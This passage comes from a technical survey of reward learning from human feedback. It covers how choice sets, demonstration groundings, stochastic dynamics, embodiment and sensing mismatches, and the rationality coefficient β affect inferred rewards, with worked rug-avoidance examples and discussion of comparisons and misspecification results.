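Other recent work deals with people's limits without changing the choice set. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), a common way to learn from several imperfect demonstrators is to assign each one a level of noise or expertise, so that the more reliable ones count for more. This suits careless demonstrators, but for the person who doesn't know route C it has the same problem as lowering β. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models people's tendency to attend to some features of a task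 and neglect others. The robot identifies the features that the first demonstrations left unclear, directs the person's attention to them and asks for more demonstrations. It then interprets the old and new demonstrations with different rationality coefficients but a single reward function.

A robot could ask about the choice set too. Freedman and colleagues suggested that the robot might watch for demonstrations that make little sense given the set it assumes, then check that set with the person. Asking people to list what they considered is not very reliable because, as Guevara notes, they misremember. The robot can avoid relying on their memory by driving route C in front of them and asking whether they prefer it to B.

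## From a demonstration to a trajectory

In the rug example, the learner could be wrong about which routes the person knew, but it assumed that they had chosen route B. It treated the route the robot recorded as the option the person picked. This is the identity grounding, and it seems to require no work.

The identity still assumes that the person chose the whole recorded trajectory, including every pause and swerve, and that the learner could carry out the same trajectory.

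### Guiding an arm by hand

Both assumptions hold fairly well when a person moves a robot's arm through the task by hand while sensors record the joint angles. Jeon and colleagues use these kinesthetic demonstrations as an example of identity grounding. The robot's own arm made the motion, so the robot can normally repeat it. The person feels where the arm is and can adjust it immediately. If nothing else in the room moves or slips, the arm goes where the person pushes it, so choosing a movement amounts to choosing a trajectory.

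Remote control is less direct. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a report by the robotics team Maniformer, describes an operator whose video feed lags behind the robot. The operator notices too late that the gripper has gone too far, waits for the picture to catch up and moves back. The grasp succeeds, but the recording contains an unintended overshoot and pause. The team also trained policies on demonstrations contaminated with detours, and the policies kept about 90 percent of the extra path length. These policies copied actions and did not infer a reward, but a reward learner that applied the identity grounding to the same recordings would count each detour as a path the person preferred to the direct one.

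The second assumption can fail even when two robots seem identical. If their joints have different zero points, the same recorded angles put the two arms in different positions. In Maniformer, a trained policy failed all 30 trials on a miscalibrated robot.

### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Researchers use the word "deterministic" for an environment's dynamics as well as for groundings. The dynamics are deterministic if each action in each state leads to exactly one next state. Because the dynamics belong to the environment and the grounding is part of the learner's model of feedback, either can be deterministic without the other.

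Jeon and colleagues ground the instruction "Avoid the rug" in a uniform distribution over the routes that stay off the rug. The grounding is a distribution even in a gridworld where nothing happens by chance. Conversely, the identity grounding maps a recording of someone driving on ice to itself, so it is deterministic even though the recording includes skids the driver did not choose.

The choice rule also produces an answer for the icy road, but the learner cannot tell from the calculation that the answer may be badly wrong.

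### Choosing a gamble without choosing to win

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that people "cannot pre-select a specific trajectory" when the dynamics involve chance, because they act on the states they see as they go along. They are objecting to Jeon and colleagues' treatment of demonstrations as choices among complete trajectories.

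A small gamble shows how much this matters. Someone can decline it, for a reward of 0, or accept it and receive +10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The expected reward of accepting is

> 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

so most people should decline. A trajectory-level model has three trajectories to consider. The obvious way to allow for chance is to multiply each one's exponential weight by the probability of its outcome. With β = 1, this gives:

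| Trajectory | Probability of the outcome | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accept and win | 0.1 | +10 | 2,203 |
| Accept and lose | 0.9 | −10 | 0.00004 |

The two trajectories that start with accepting hold nearly all the weight, so the model predicts that the person accepts with a probability of about 0.9995. If the learner instead works out the expected reward first and then applies the exponential, it gets

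> P(accept) = exp(−8) / (exp(−8) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.0003

The two calculations differ only in whether the averaging comes before or after the exponential. Taking the exponential first lets one excellent outcome dominate the average. The gamble is then effectively worth ln(2,203), or about +7.7, which is the full value of the prize minus 2.3. That 2.3, the logarithm of 10, is the only penalty for the person usually losing.

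Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this penalty as a "log cost" that the modelled person can accept to get a better outcome. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) similarly attributes the trajectory-level model's error to an implicit assumption that people control the dynamics as well as their own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true odds. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, calls this optimism bias and gives the example of a lottery, where knowing that someone won should not change our estimate of the odds.

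Gleave and Toyer give a two-path example, simplified from one in Brian Ziebart's doctoral thesis. The longer path always reaches a goal worth 1, while the shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The trajectory-level model can predict that someone who values early rewards enough would take the shortcut, even though the longer path always has the higher expected return.

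The rule causes errors when a reward learner uses it to infer rewards from choices. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the prize in the gamble being worth 10 or 1 to this person, who then declines. Under the expected-reward model, almost anyone would decline in either case, so the probabilities hardly change. Under the trajectory-level model, someone who valued the prize at 10 would decline only about once in 2,200 times, while someone who valued it at 1 would decline 79 percent of the time. The probability that the prize is worth 10 therefore drops from 0.5 to about 0.0006.

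If the robot can later buy the prize for certain at a cost of 3, it refuses. For a person who values the prize at 10, this refusal loses a net reward of 7. With the expected-reward model, the robot would have valued the prize at 5.5 on average and bought it.

Bad luck causes a similar problem. If the odds are reversed, so that the gamble pays +10 nine times out of ten, a sensible person accepts, but one time in ten they still lose. The recorded trajectory then ends in a reward of −10, and the identity grounding treats that trajectory as the option they picked. The trajectory-level model gives this demonstration a probability of about one in four billion, so the learner will favor almost any reward function under which losing isn't bad.

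### Action values and causal entropy

The repair is to treat the action as the thing the person chose. Ghosal and colleagues go step by step, as Larian and colleagues do, and score each action by a long-run value Q. With β = 1 and no discounting of later rewards, their model comes down to three lines:

> Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′
>
> V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s
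>
> P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first line takes a plain average over chance outcomes, because the person can't influence them. The second line uses exponentials for the person's own later choices, because the person controls those, apart from occasional mistakes. To use the model, the learner starts at the end of the task and works backwards.

In the original gamble, accepting has Q = −8 and declining has Q = 0, so the predicted probability of accepting is a sensible 0.0003. In the favourable gamble, the person accepts with probability 0.9997 and then loses with probability 0.1, so the unlucky demonstration has a probability of about 0.1. The chance of losing after accepting is the same for every reward function, so the loss no longer affects the update.

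The idea behind these equations goes back to Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. He and his colleagues had introduced the trajectory-level model two years earlier on the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the most uncertain distribution that still agrees with the data. Entropy measures that uncertainty. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts:

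> entropy of the trajectory = entropy of the state transitions + causal entropy of the actions

A model that maximises the total entropy leans towards actions with unpredictable results, because the total includes randomness in the outcomes as well as in the person's choices. Ziebart's solution was to maximise only the causal entropy, which is the uncertainty in each action given what the person had seen by the time they took it. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, designed the principle for situations where people learn information step by step. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) states the requirement that an action must not depend on states that come later. For example, a gambler's choice to bet cannot depend on whether the bet wins.

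If nothing happens by chance, the first part of the entropy is zero and the two models agree exactly. In the rug example, suppose routes A and B share their first step and C starts differently. For w = 1.5, the three lines above give a probability of 0.51 that the person takes route B, the same as when they choose once among complete routes. The ordinary Q that Larian and colleagues use, which is calculated for the best possible actions from then on, gives 0.46 because the shared first step's value comes from route B alone. In Ghosal and colleagues' version, that step has some extra value because it also leads to A.

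Using a distribution over trajectories therefore fixes the failure caused by chance. Jeon and colleagues' general rule already does this, because it averages the reward over whatever distribution an option leads to. If the option is "accept the gamble" rather than "accept and win", the rule gives 0.0003. In a footnote, they also mention a version with actions and Q-values. So Ghosal and colleagues' objection applies only to the way Jeon and colleagues describe demonstrations.

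The fix works only if the learner uses the probabilities the person believed. Someone who wrongly thinks the chance of winning is 0.6 expects an average reward of +2 and will probably accept. Under the true odds this choice looks reckless, so a learner that uses them may infer that the person wants the prize far more than they do.

It also needs a model of the dynamics, which is often unavailable for large problems. Gleave and Toyer describe two popular methods that don't need one, guided cost learning and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Guided cost learning estimates the sum over trajectories by importance sampling. It is well founded only when the dynamics are deterministic, and many of the key results for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning also hold only then. Applying either method to a stochastic environment could reintroduce the error that causal entropy was meant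 to remove.

### A demonstrator with a different body

Many researchers now record people doing a task with their own hands, because collecting data this way doesn't require a robot. But a reward function defined on the robot's trajectories can't score a recording of human movements, so the learner needs a grounding that translates those movements into robot trajectories.

Suppose the person cares a lot about keeping the rug clean (w = 4) and steps over it. A camera records a straight path to the door, but the robot has wheels and cannot step over the rug. The demonstration becomes route A if the grounding preserves the person's position on the floor plan, and route C if it preserves whether the body touches the rug. With the same three candidate values and β = 1, the learner assigns w = 4 a probability of 0.0003 under the first grounding and 0.73 under the second. Both groundings are reasonable,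 and the right choice depends on whether the person cared about the straight line or the clean rug, which is what the demonstration was meant to reveal.

A distribution helps less here than it did with the gamble. The learner can give each grounding a probability of one half, work out how likely the demonstration is under each, and average the two results. Its beliefs are then 0.39 in w = 0, 0.22 in w = 1.5 and 0.39 in w = 4, not far from where they started. The learner avoids false confidence, but it learns very little about the rug. For a gamble, the learner should average the rewards before applying the exponential. It should not do that with A and C, because the person knew they were stepping over the rug and only the learner is uncertain. To reduce that uncertainty, the learner needs separate evidence about how the two bodies correspond.

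Some human motions have no counterpart on the robot. Maniformer used computer models of 25 two-armed robots to test 10,075 positions, trying to point a tool in 64 directions at each. In a vertical slice through the shoulder, humanoid arms could reach at best 55 percent of positions and, on average, only 41 percent of directions. Arms mounted on a table could reach 91 percent of positions and 75 percent of directions by the same measures. A grounding that matches only the gripper's position to the hand's will often require a pose the robot can't adopt.

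In *GIFT*, Sarusi (2026) built such a translation for a robot hand. A person wore a head camera and a sensing glove and repeatedly picked up and held a plastic cup, with no robot present. The 73 recording sessions produced 38,150 frames. The glove measures how far each of the five fingers bends, but the robot hand has seven motors. A single thumb reading has to drive three joints, so Sarusi recorded matching human and robot thumb poses at a few points and fitted a smooth curve between them.

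Force also had to be translated, because the robot's fingers have no touch sensors. The glove records fingertip force in newtons. On the robot, an estimator compares the current in each motor with the current needed to make the same movement in empty air, and converts the difference into newtons.

Sarusi then trained three policies on the same demonstrations. The policy that received only camera images failed all 15 attempts to grasp the cup. The policy that also received the hand's position succeeded in all 25 of its attempts, as did the one that received images, position and force. The policy with force information gripped the cup more gently, typically with 1.20 newtons rather than 2.55. The study had a single author and tested one cup in one position, the arm followed a fixed path, and the person recording the successes knew which policy was running. The difference in grip force was still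 large and consistent.

These policies imitate demonstrations without inferring rewards, but the result shows that translating a demonstration into a trajectory can lose information. If the translation keeps only finger positions, a gentle grip and a tight one become almost the same trajectory. A reward learner then couldn't infer that the person wanted to hold the cup gently, however many demonstrations it received.

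Other researchers make the human and robot bodies more alike so there is less to translate. In *OSMO* (2025), the person and the robot wear the same tactile glove. The robot, trained on human demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard, erased an average of 71.69 percent of the marker pixels over 12 attempts. Versions without touch did worse, often because they pressed too lightly or lost the sponge. *Feel the Force* (2025) represents the hand and the gripper by a shared set of key points. This assumes that the cameras are calibrated and the hand starts in the same pose as the gripper. Both groups found that video alone wasn't enough when the task depended on contact forces.

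### A demonstrator with different senses

The person may also act on something the learner can't observe. In one Maniformer experiment, a robot had to choose which arm to use, and the right choice depended on information outside its recorded camera view. The operators could see this information and chose correctly. Policies trained on their demonstrations picked the right arm 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

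A reward learner would go wrong in a different way. Suppose the correct arm is worth 4 and the wrong arm 0, so that at β = 1 the operator picks correctly 98 percent of the time. If each arm is correct in half of the demonstrations, the recordings show the same opening image followed by the left arm half the time and the right arm the other half. If the learner assumes the image contains everything relevant, it concludes that the two arms are equally good, even though the operator strongly preferred one of them in every demonstration. People who write example answers for a language model can mislead it in the same way if they rely on facts it doesn't have.

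Unlike with the gamble, a distribution over trajectories doesn't solve this problem. The learner could consider both possible positions of the target, but averaging over them predicts an even split between the arms, whatever the correct arm is worth. The demonstrations become informative only if the learner has some evidence of where the target was in each one. For instance, if a later frame showed the target in the left gripper, the learner could infer that it had been on the left and that the operator had chosen the correct arm.

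Work on imitation has studied when such evidence is enough. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns but is filmed without sound. The learner can't hear the horns but can still reproduce the driver's decisions from other variables in the recording. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden variables that the demonstrator sees from those that nobody sees. The first kind explains the demonstrator's choices, while the second is noise that affects both the situation and the action. The learner can easily mistake the resulting correlation for the demonstrator's reason for acting. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a learner can infer something about the variables that only the demonstrator sees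 from the history of the trajectory.

Swamy, Choudhury and Bagnell (2022) also use history in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, and find that how the learner is trained matters. A learner that trains only on recordings treats its own early mistakes as though the expert had made them, so it can misread the history it has created. One that practises during training learns to recover from those mistakes. A reward learner has an easier job than a policy in one respect, because it can watch a whole recording before deciding what the first action meant, while a policy has to choose an arm before the object comes into view.

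Preventing the mismatch during data collection is often simpler. *Vision in Action* (2025) lets the operator see only what the robot sees. To find a hidden object, the operator has to move the robot's camera, and the search becomes part of the demonstration. Once Maniformer's demonstrations also included an active search, its policies picked the correct arm 100 percent of the time.

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, went further and hid information from the demonstrator that the robot had. Operators used a robot arm to push a peg into a matching hole. In half of the demonstrations, software masked the hole's shape on their screen, so they had to feel their way in, which took more steps. After training on only two shapes, the policy copied from operators who couldn't see the hole's shape inserted two new shapes in 100 and 96 percent of attempts,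 compared with 20 and 17 percent for the policy copied from operators who could. Since the robot trained on the full images in both cases, the improvement came from copying the operators' search rather than from a closer match between what the operator and the robot could see.

A reward learner can also misinterpret an operator's search. In the two-arm example, if looking first lowers the reward by 1, an operator who can't see the target expects 2 from guessing and 3 from looking and then using the correct arm, so it makes sense to look. But if the learner assumes the operator knew where the target was all along, looking only lowers the reward, so the learner may infer that the operator enjoys moving the camera.

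The learner can avoid this mistake if it knows that the operator had only the robot's view. In that case, the operator was as uncertain about the target's position as the learner is, as with the outcome of the gamble. Averaging the reward over the possible positions is therefore correct, and the learner can use the same repair as it does for chance.

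## How much error to allow in each kind of feedback

Even with the right choice set and grounding, the learner needs a value for the rationality coefficient β, which sets how reliable the person's choice is assumed to be. Researchers often choose this value without much thought. According to Ghosal and colleagues, some leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, and others use one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

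In the rug example, the learner's conclusion from a demonstration of route B depends heavily on β:

| β | Belief in w = 0 | Belief in w = 1.5 | Belief in w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.994 | 0.003 |

For someone with w = 4, taking B instead of C is a mistake that leaves them two steps worse off. They make it 12 percent of the time at β = 1 but only 0.25 percent of the time at β = 3. If they do take B by mistake, a learner that assumes β = 1 needs two demonstrations of C before it favours w = 4 over w = 1.5, while a learner that assumes β = 3 needs four.

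### Where the exponential comes from

The choice rule could have taken many other forms. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They assume that the person's average reward falls short of the best available reward by a fixed amount ε:

> Σ P(c) · r(ψ(c)) = best available reward − ε

Many probability distributions meet this condition, and Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no further assumptions about the person. To find it, attach a multiplier β to the condition on the average and a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero gives

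> −ln P(c) − 1 + β · r(ψ(c)) + λ = 0

so P(c) is proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))). Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε means a lower β. For a person who does worse than chance, β is negative.

In this derivation, β depends on both the person and the situation. In the rug example, someone with w = 1.5 and β = 1 loses an average of 0.34 steps. Someone with w = 4 who loses the same amount has a β of 0.81, because their bad options are worse. So there is no reason to expect one β to fit a person's demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

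The derivation also fixes only the average size of the person's mistakes and assumes no pattern in them beyond larger ones being rarer. Real mistakes often have a pattern. Suppose someone with w = 4 believes that route C takes 11 steps when it takes 8. They will always choose B and lose two steps each time. The exponential rule with the same average loss has β ≈ 0.14 and predicts that they choose C 48 percent of the time, B 36 percent and A 16 percent, even though they never choose A or C.

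### Measuring β on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it is worth measuring β for each kind of feedback. They first gave the person a reward function that the learner also knew, asked for feedback according to it, and found the β that made this feedback most likely. For choices from a fixed set, this β makes the rule's average reward equal the person's, so the calibration in effect measures ε.

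The simulated tests used a 10-by-10 grid of squares in four colours, with a reward for each colour and 1,000 candidate reward functions. The simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then five on an unknown one. Regret is the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot fails to achieve, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random.

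The fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average for demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals alike. Learners that used it did about as well as learners given the true value. A learner with β fixed at 1 did much worse when the person was less reliable than that value implies. When the person was more reliable, fixing β at 1 barely raised the regret, although the inferred reward values were further from the true ones.

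### Why too high is worse than too low

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain this asymmetry. One concerns a person who makes a mistake. If the option they chose is worse than the best one by some gap, then

> P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β × gap)

The probability of the true reward function therefore shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a gap of two steps, the limit is 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.0025 at β = 3.

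Another says that a higher β makes the learner more confident, as it did after the demonstration of route B.

The remaining proposition, that a low β does no harm if the person never errs, is not true in general. It rests on the true reward function still being among those that make the choice most likely, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, which also depends on the reward. For example, someone with w = 1.2 who never errs will choose route B. At β = 1, the probability of B is 0.47 for w = 1.2 but 0.51 for w = 1.5, so the learner favours 1.5 over the true value, and more demonstrations of B strengthen this error.

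It is still true that the best of n options has a probability of at least 1/n, whatever β is, and this weaker claim supports the asymmetry. With three routes, one correct choice can't make the true reward function look very unlikely, but one mistake can if β is high. An error caused by a low β may also leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. In the next room, for instance, crossing the rug is better than the detour for both w = 1.2 and w = 1.5. So Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err on the low side when β is uncertain is sound for interpreting feedback, although the learner will need more feedback.

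### Mistakes that follow a pattern

To find out whether a fitted β also helps with systematic mistakes, Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases:

- Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards.
- People with an extremal bias paid attention mainly to the most intense moments.
- Optimists and pessimists misjudged the chances of good and bad outcomes.

Fitting β lowered regret for demonstrations from myopic people and extremal people, but not from optimistic people. For people who were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. These averages have standard errors of around 0.1, so the last two are too close to tell apart. For myopic people, fitting β also helped substantially with comparisons but made no significant difference with stop signals.

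Fitting β works when the value measured on one reward function also suits others. This held for myopia, but for optimism the best β varied between reward functions. Strong optimism also produced behaviour that the exponential rule could not reproduce with any reward function. The rule reproduced extremely myopic behaviour well, but about equally well with every reward function, so the learner could not tell which was true.

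The person who overestimates route C shows both outcomes. If the researcher fits β to their choices at w = 4, the result is 0.14, and after 100 demonstrations of B the learner assigns probability 0.86 to w = 4. With β = 1, it would have practically ruled that value out after a handful of demonstrations. But if the researcher fits β to their choices at w = 0, where they correctly take route A every time, the result is infinite. The learner then assigns probability 1 to w = 1.5 after a single demonstration of B.

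Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. Participants steered a marker with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and it kept sliding in the same direction if they pressed nothing. For the comparisons, they had unlimited time and a count of the steps on each colour. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β using data from the other four.

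The fitted β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 tests came from seven people, so they are not fully independent and the p-values may be too low. The participants were following a reward function shown on the screen, and people may be more or less reliable when they act on their own wishes. A researcher can't fit β to those wishes without already knowing them.

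### When a comparison is worth more than a demonstration

Ghosal and colleagues found that, when a person is equally reliable at both, a demonstration reveals more than a comparison only if that reliability is fairly high. At low β, the best available comparison was more informative than the best available demonstration, even though a demonstration is a choice from far more options.

The rug example has the same crossover. The table gives, in bits, the average information about w that the learner gains from one piece of feedback. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, and the learner initially needs 1.58 bits to be certain of w.

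| β | Demonstration from {A, B, C} | Comparison of A with C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.74 |

At β = 0.1, an unreliable person demonstrates route B about a third of the time. That demonstration is almost useless because all three values of w predict B about equally well. The comparison leaves B out, so the person has to choose between the two routes that best separate the candidate values of w. At β = 3, a demonstration of B is strong evidence for w = 1.5, and the comparison loses that evidence.

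Ghosal and colleagues give the same explanation using an artificial example with a few extreme options and many cautious ones. An unreliable person often picks a cautious option, which reveals less. The paper also shows that demonstrations can become more useful than comparisons again as the number of things the person might care about grows. A comparison is useful only if it concerns something the person cares about, and with more possibilities, the learner is more likely to ask about the wrong one.

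When the learner chooses what to ask for, β affects both the request and how the learner interprets the answer. In one simulation, the true values of β were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop signals, while the default learner assumed 1 for all of them. The correct β mattered most for choosing the request, because the default learner undervalued comparisons. In another simulation, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the learner assumed 10, and the correct β mattered more for interpreting the answers. Underestimating β is therefore less safe when the learner also decides what to ask for.

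### Near-identical options

The exponential rule has another problem that no value of β fixes. Suppose the learner's choice set contains three copies of route C, with trivial differences such as a slightly wider turn behind the cupboard. After a demonstration of B at β = 1, the beliefs in w = 0, 1.5 and 4 are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, compared with 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16 when C appears only once. The belief in w = 4 falls by almost half, although the copies don't differ in any way the person cares about. The rule counts each copy as a separate option, so it gives someone who wanted to avoid the rug a lower probability of choosing B.

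This error comes from the same property that makes McFadden's sampling method work. The ratio of A's probability to B's can't depend on what else is in the set, so every added copy of C reduces both in equal proportion. A comparison limits this error because it has only two options. A demonstration is an implicit choice from a continuous range of paths, and some kinds of path have many more near-copies than others.

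In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people behave as the standard rule predicts. Online participants chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When each side had one good path, 47.5 percent went left. A second group, of 37 people, saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The standard rule predicted that 23 percent would go left, but 41 percent did. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 57 percent, so the result only narrowly rules out the prediction.

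Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to divide each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the trajectories in the set:

> P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′), where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ in the set

The similarity s is highest when two trajectories have the same features, such as length and distance from the obstacle, and falls towards zero as their features become more different. If the copies of C count as identical and the other routes as completely different, each copy's weight is divided by three, so the copies together count as one route and the beliefs return to 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16. For the second group in the online study, this rule predicted 47.5 percent, which did not differ significantly from the 41 percent observed.

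Without the correction, a learner concludes too little from a demonstration with many near-copies and too much from one with few. In simulations, though, each rule gave better inferences when the simulated people followed it, so the correction helps only to the extent that people treat similar paths as one option.

Twelve people also guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. The learner had to sample alternative paths, so the researchers repeated each inference with ten different samples. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop and the learner used a single demonstration, the corrected rule gave more consistent results than the standard rule if each sample held 100 paths or fewer. The two rules were equally consistent with 300 or more. When the learner combined all twelve people's demonstrations, the standard rule was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards,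 so this test can't show which rule was more accurate.

### What unlimited data can repair

More feedback corrects some wrong assumptions about the person and makes others worse. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which assumptions belong to each group when a learner has unlimited demonstrations. It uses two standards: the inferred reward function must rank all policies in the same order as the true one, or it must only have the same best policies.

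| The learner assumes that the person | Errors that leave the full ranking correct | Errors that leave the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | None | None |
| Chooses actions by the exponential rule, with Q calculated for the best later actions | A wrong β | Any pattern of mistakes, if the best actions are still the likeliest and every action has some chance |
| Maximises reward plus causal entropy | A wrong weight on the entropy | Some others, with no simple description |

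A wrong β does no harm here because choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward. If the learner assumes β = 3 for a person whose β is 1, it infers a reward function one third as large, which ranks policies in the same order.

This appears to contradict Ghosal and colleagues, who found that β matters a great deal. The results differ partly because their learner had only five pieces of feedback, and partly because they scaled every candidate reward function to the same length, so the learner couldn't make up for a wrong β by shrinking the reward. The rug example has the same restriction because a step always subtracts 1 from the reward. This is why the person with w = 1.2 misled the learner no matter how many times they demonstrated B.

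Errors about the environment are more serious. Many models discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured errors in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it ranks policies the same way as the true one. They proved that even the smallest error in γ or in the environment's dynamics can produce an error of about 0.5, which means the inferred and true reward functions are nearly unrelated.

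The reason is that a learner can add a bonus to the reward without changing anyone's behaviour. Let Φ give each state any number, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Along a trajectory each Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and with the right discount they cancel. If the learner's γ differs slightly from the person's, each move leaves behind

> (difference between the two values of γ) × Φ(s′)

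This remainder can be as large as we like, because Φ can be.

The proof therefore depends on allowing reward functions with enormous bonuses that hardly affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one stays among them. In the rug example, only w is unknown, so the candidates can't include such bonuses. The result shows that a learner needs a reason to exclude strange reward functions, but not every small error in γ ruins the inference.

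Skalse and Abate also proved that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward function. Learners always make such errors because they estimate behaviour from limited samples. But Skalse and Abate's scale ignores the strength of preferences. Someone who barely prefers route A to route C behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers C to A, and the scale counts them as far apart even though confusing them would do either one very little harm.

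In an earlier analysis, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measured error as the straight-line distance between two reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be large for two reward functions that rank every policy the same way and tiny for two that rank them in opposite orders. They also object that the analysis assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false.

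### A separate β for each person

Since people differ in reliability, a learner with feedback from many of them could estimate a β for each. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do this for people who compare pairs of answers from a language model. Reliability becomes a function σ of what the learner knows about the person, x, such as their age or other demographic details:

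> P(the person prefers answer 1 to answer 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x) · (r₁ − r₀)))

A negative σ describes someone who tends to prefer the worse answer. The algorithm alternates between improving its estimates of the reward function and σ, holding one fixed while it improves the other. Liu and colleagues prove that it converges if it starts close enough to the true values.

As with β, only the product of σ and the reward difference affects the predictions. Even reversing the sign of both changes nothing, so perverse people judging by one reward function look exactly like sensible people judging by its opposite. Liu and colleagues resolve this by fixing part of σ in advance:

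> σ(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x)

Here γ stands for the weights to be learned, not the discount, and ψ₀ is a known function that is not zero everywhere. The data then show how reliable people are relative to this assumed baseline. Some assumption like this seems unavoidable. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner can't recover both a reward function and a model of the person's behaviour from one set of data just by favouring simple explanations.

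The method also assumes that people share one reward function and differ only in reliability. If a minority wants different answers from a language model than the majority does, the method may rate them as unreliable judges and give their comparisons less weight.

When x contains only facts about the person, σ also doesn't depend on the question. The choice rule already allows for questions that are hard because the two answers have nearly equal reward, since it predicts a nearly even split between them. But people can also struggle to judge answers that differ greatly in quality, such as two long mathematical proofs, only one of which is correct. With the same σ for every question, the learner would treat people's near-random choices as evidence that the two proofs are about equally good.

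## Comparisons between two behaviours

Someone who picks the better of two proofs is giving the kind of feedback that is simplest to model. The choice set contains only the two trajectories on show and the grounding is the identity, so the choice rule has just two terms in its denominator:

> P(B over A) = exp(β · r(B)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(B) − r(A))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It predicts an even split between two trajectories with equal reward. At β = 1, when two trajectories differ in reward by two units, the person picks the better one 88 percent of the time. If the person never errs, choosing B over A gives a single inequality, r(B) ≥ r(A).

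In the rug example, suppose the person watches the robot take routes A and B and picks B. The probabilities the learner gives to w = 0, 1.5 and 4 become 0.06, 0.40 and 0.54. They would be the same after a demonstration of B by someone who knew only A and B, because the choice set is the same. The learner had to guess that set for the demonstration, but it chose the set for this comparison.

### Judging what one cannot do

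A person can judge behaviour that they couldn't have produced. The person with w = 4 who doesn't know about route C will never demonstrate it, but the learner can show it to them. If they pick B over A and then C over B, the learner's belief in w = 4 rises to 0.75. When the same person gave demonstrations, a learner that assumed they knew all three routes became almost certain of the wrong value. Someone whose joystick always spills the coffee can still prefer a clip of a full cup.

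The learner now has to find trajectories worth showing. Jeon and colleagues cite methods for selecting questions automatically, including one that constructs new trajectories. They also point out that an answer reveals only how the person values the differences between the two options. Routes A and B both end at the door, so preferring B shows nothing about how much the person wants the robot to get there. A demonstration of B can show this if the choice set includes paths that never reach the door.

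### Where a clip is heading

Whole trajectories can take a long time to watch, so researchers often show people short clips instead. To apply the Bradley–Terry model, the learner then needs a reward for each clip. Most methods use the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where the clip starts and where it is heading. They propose to score a clip by its regret:

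> regret of a clip = V(start) − (reward inside the clip + V(end))

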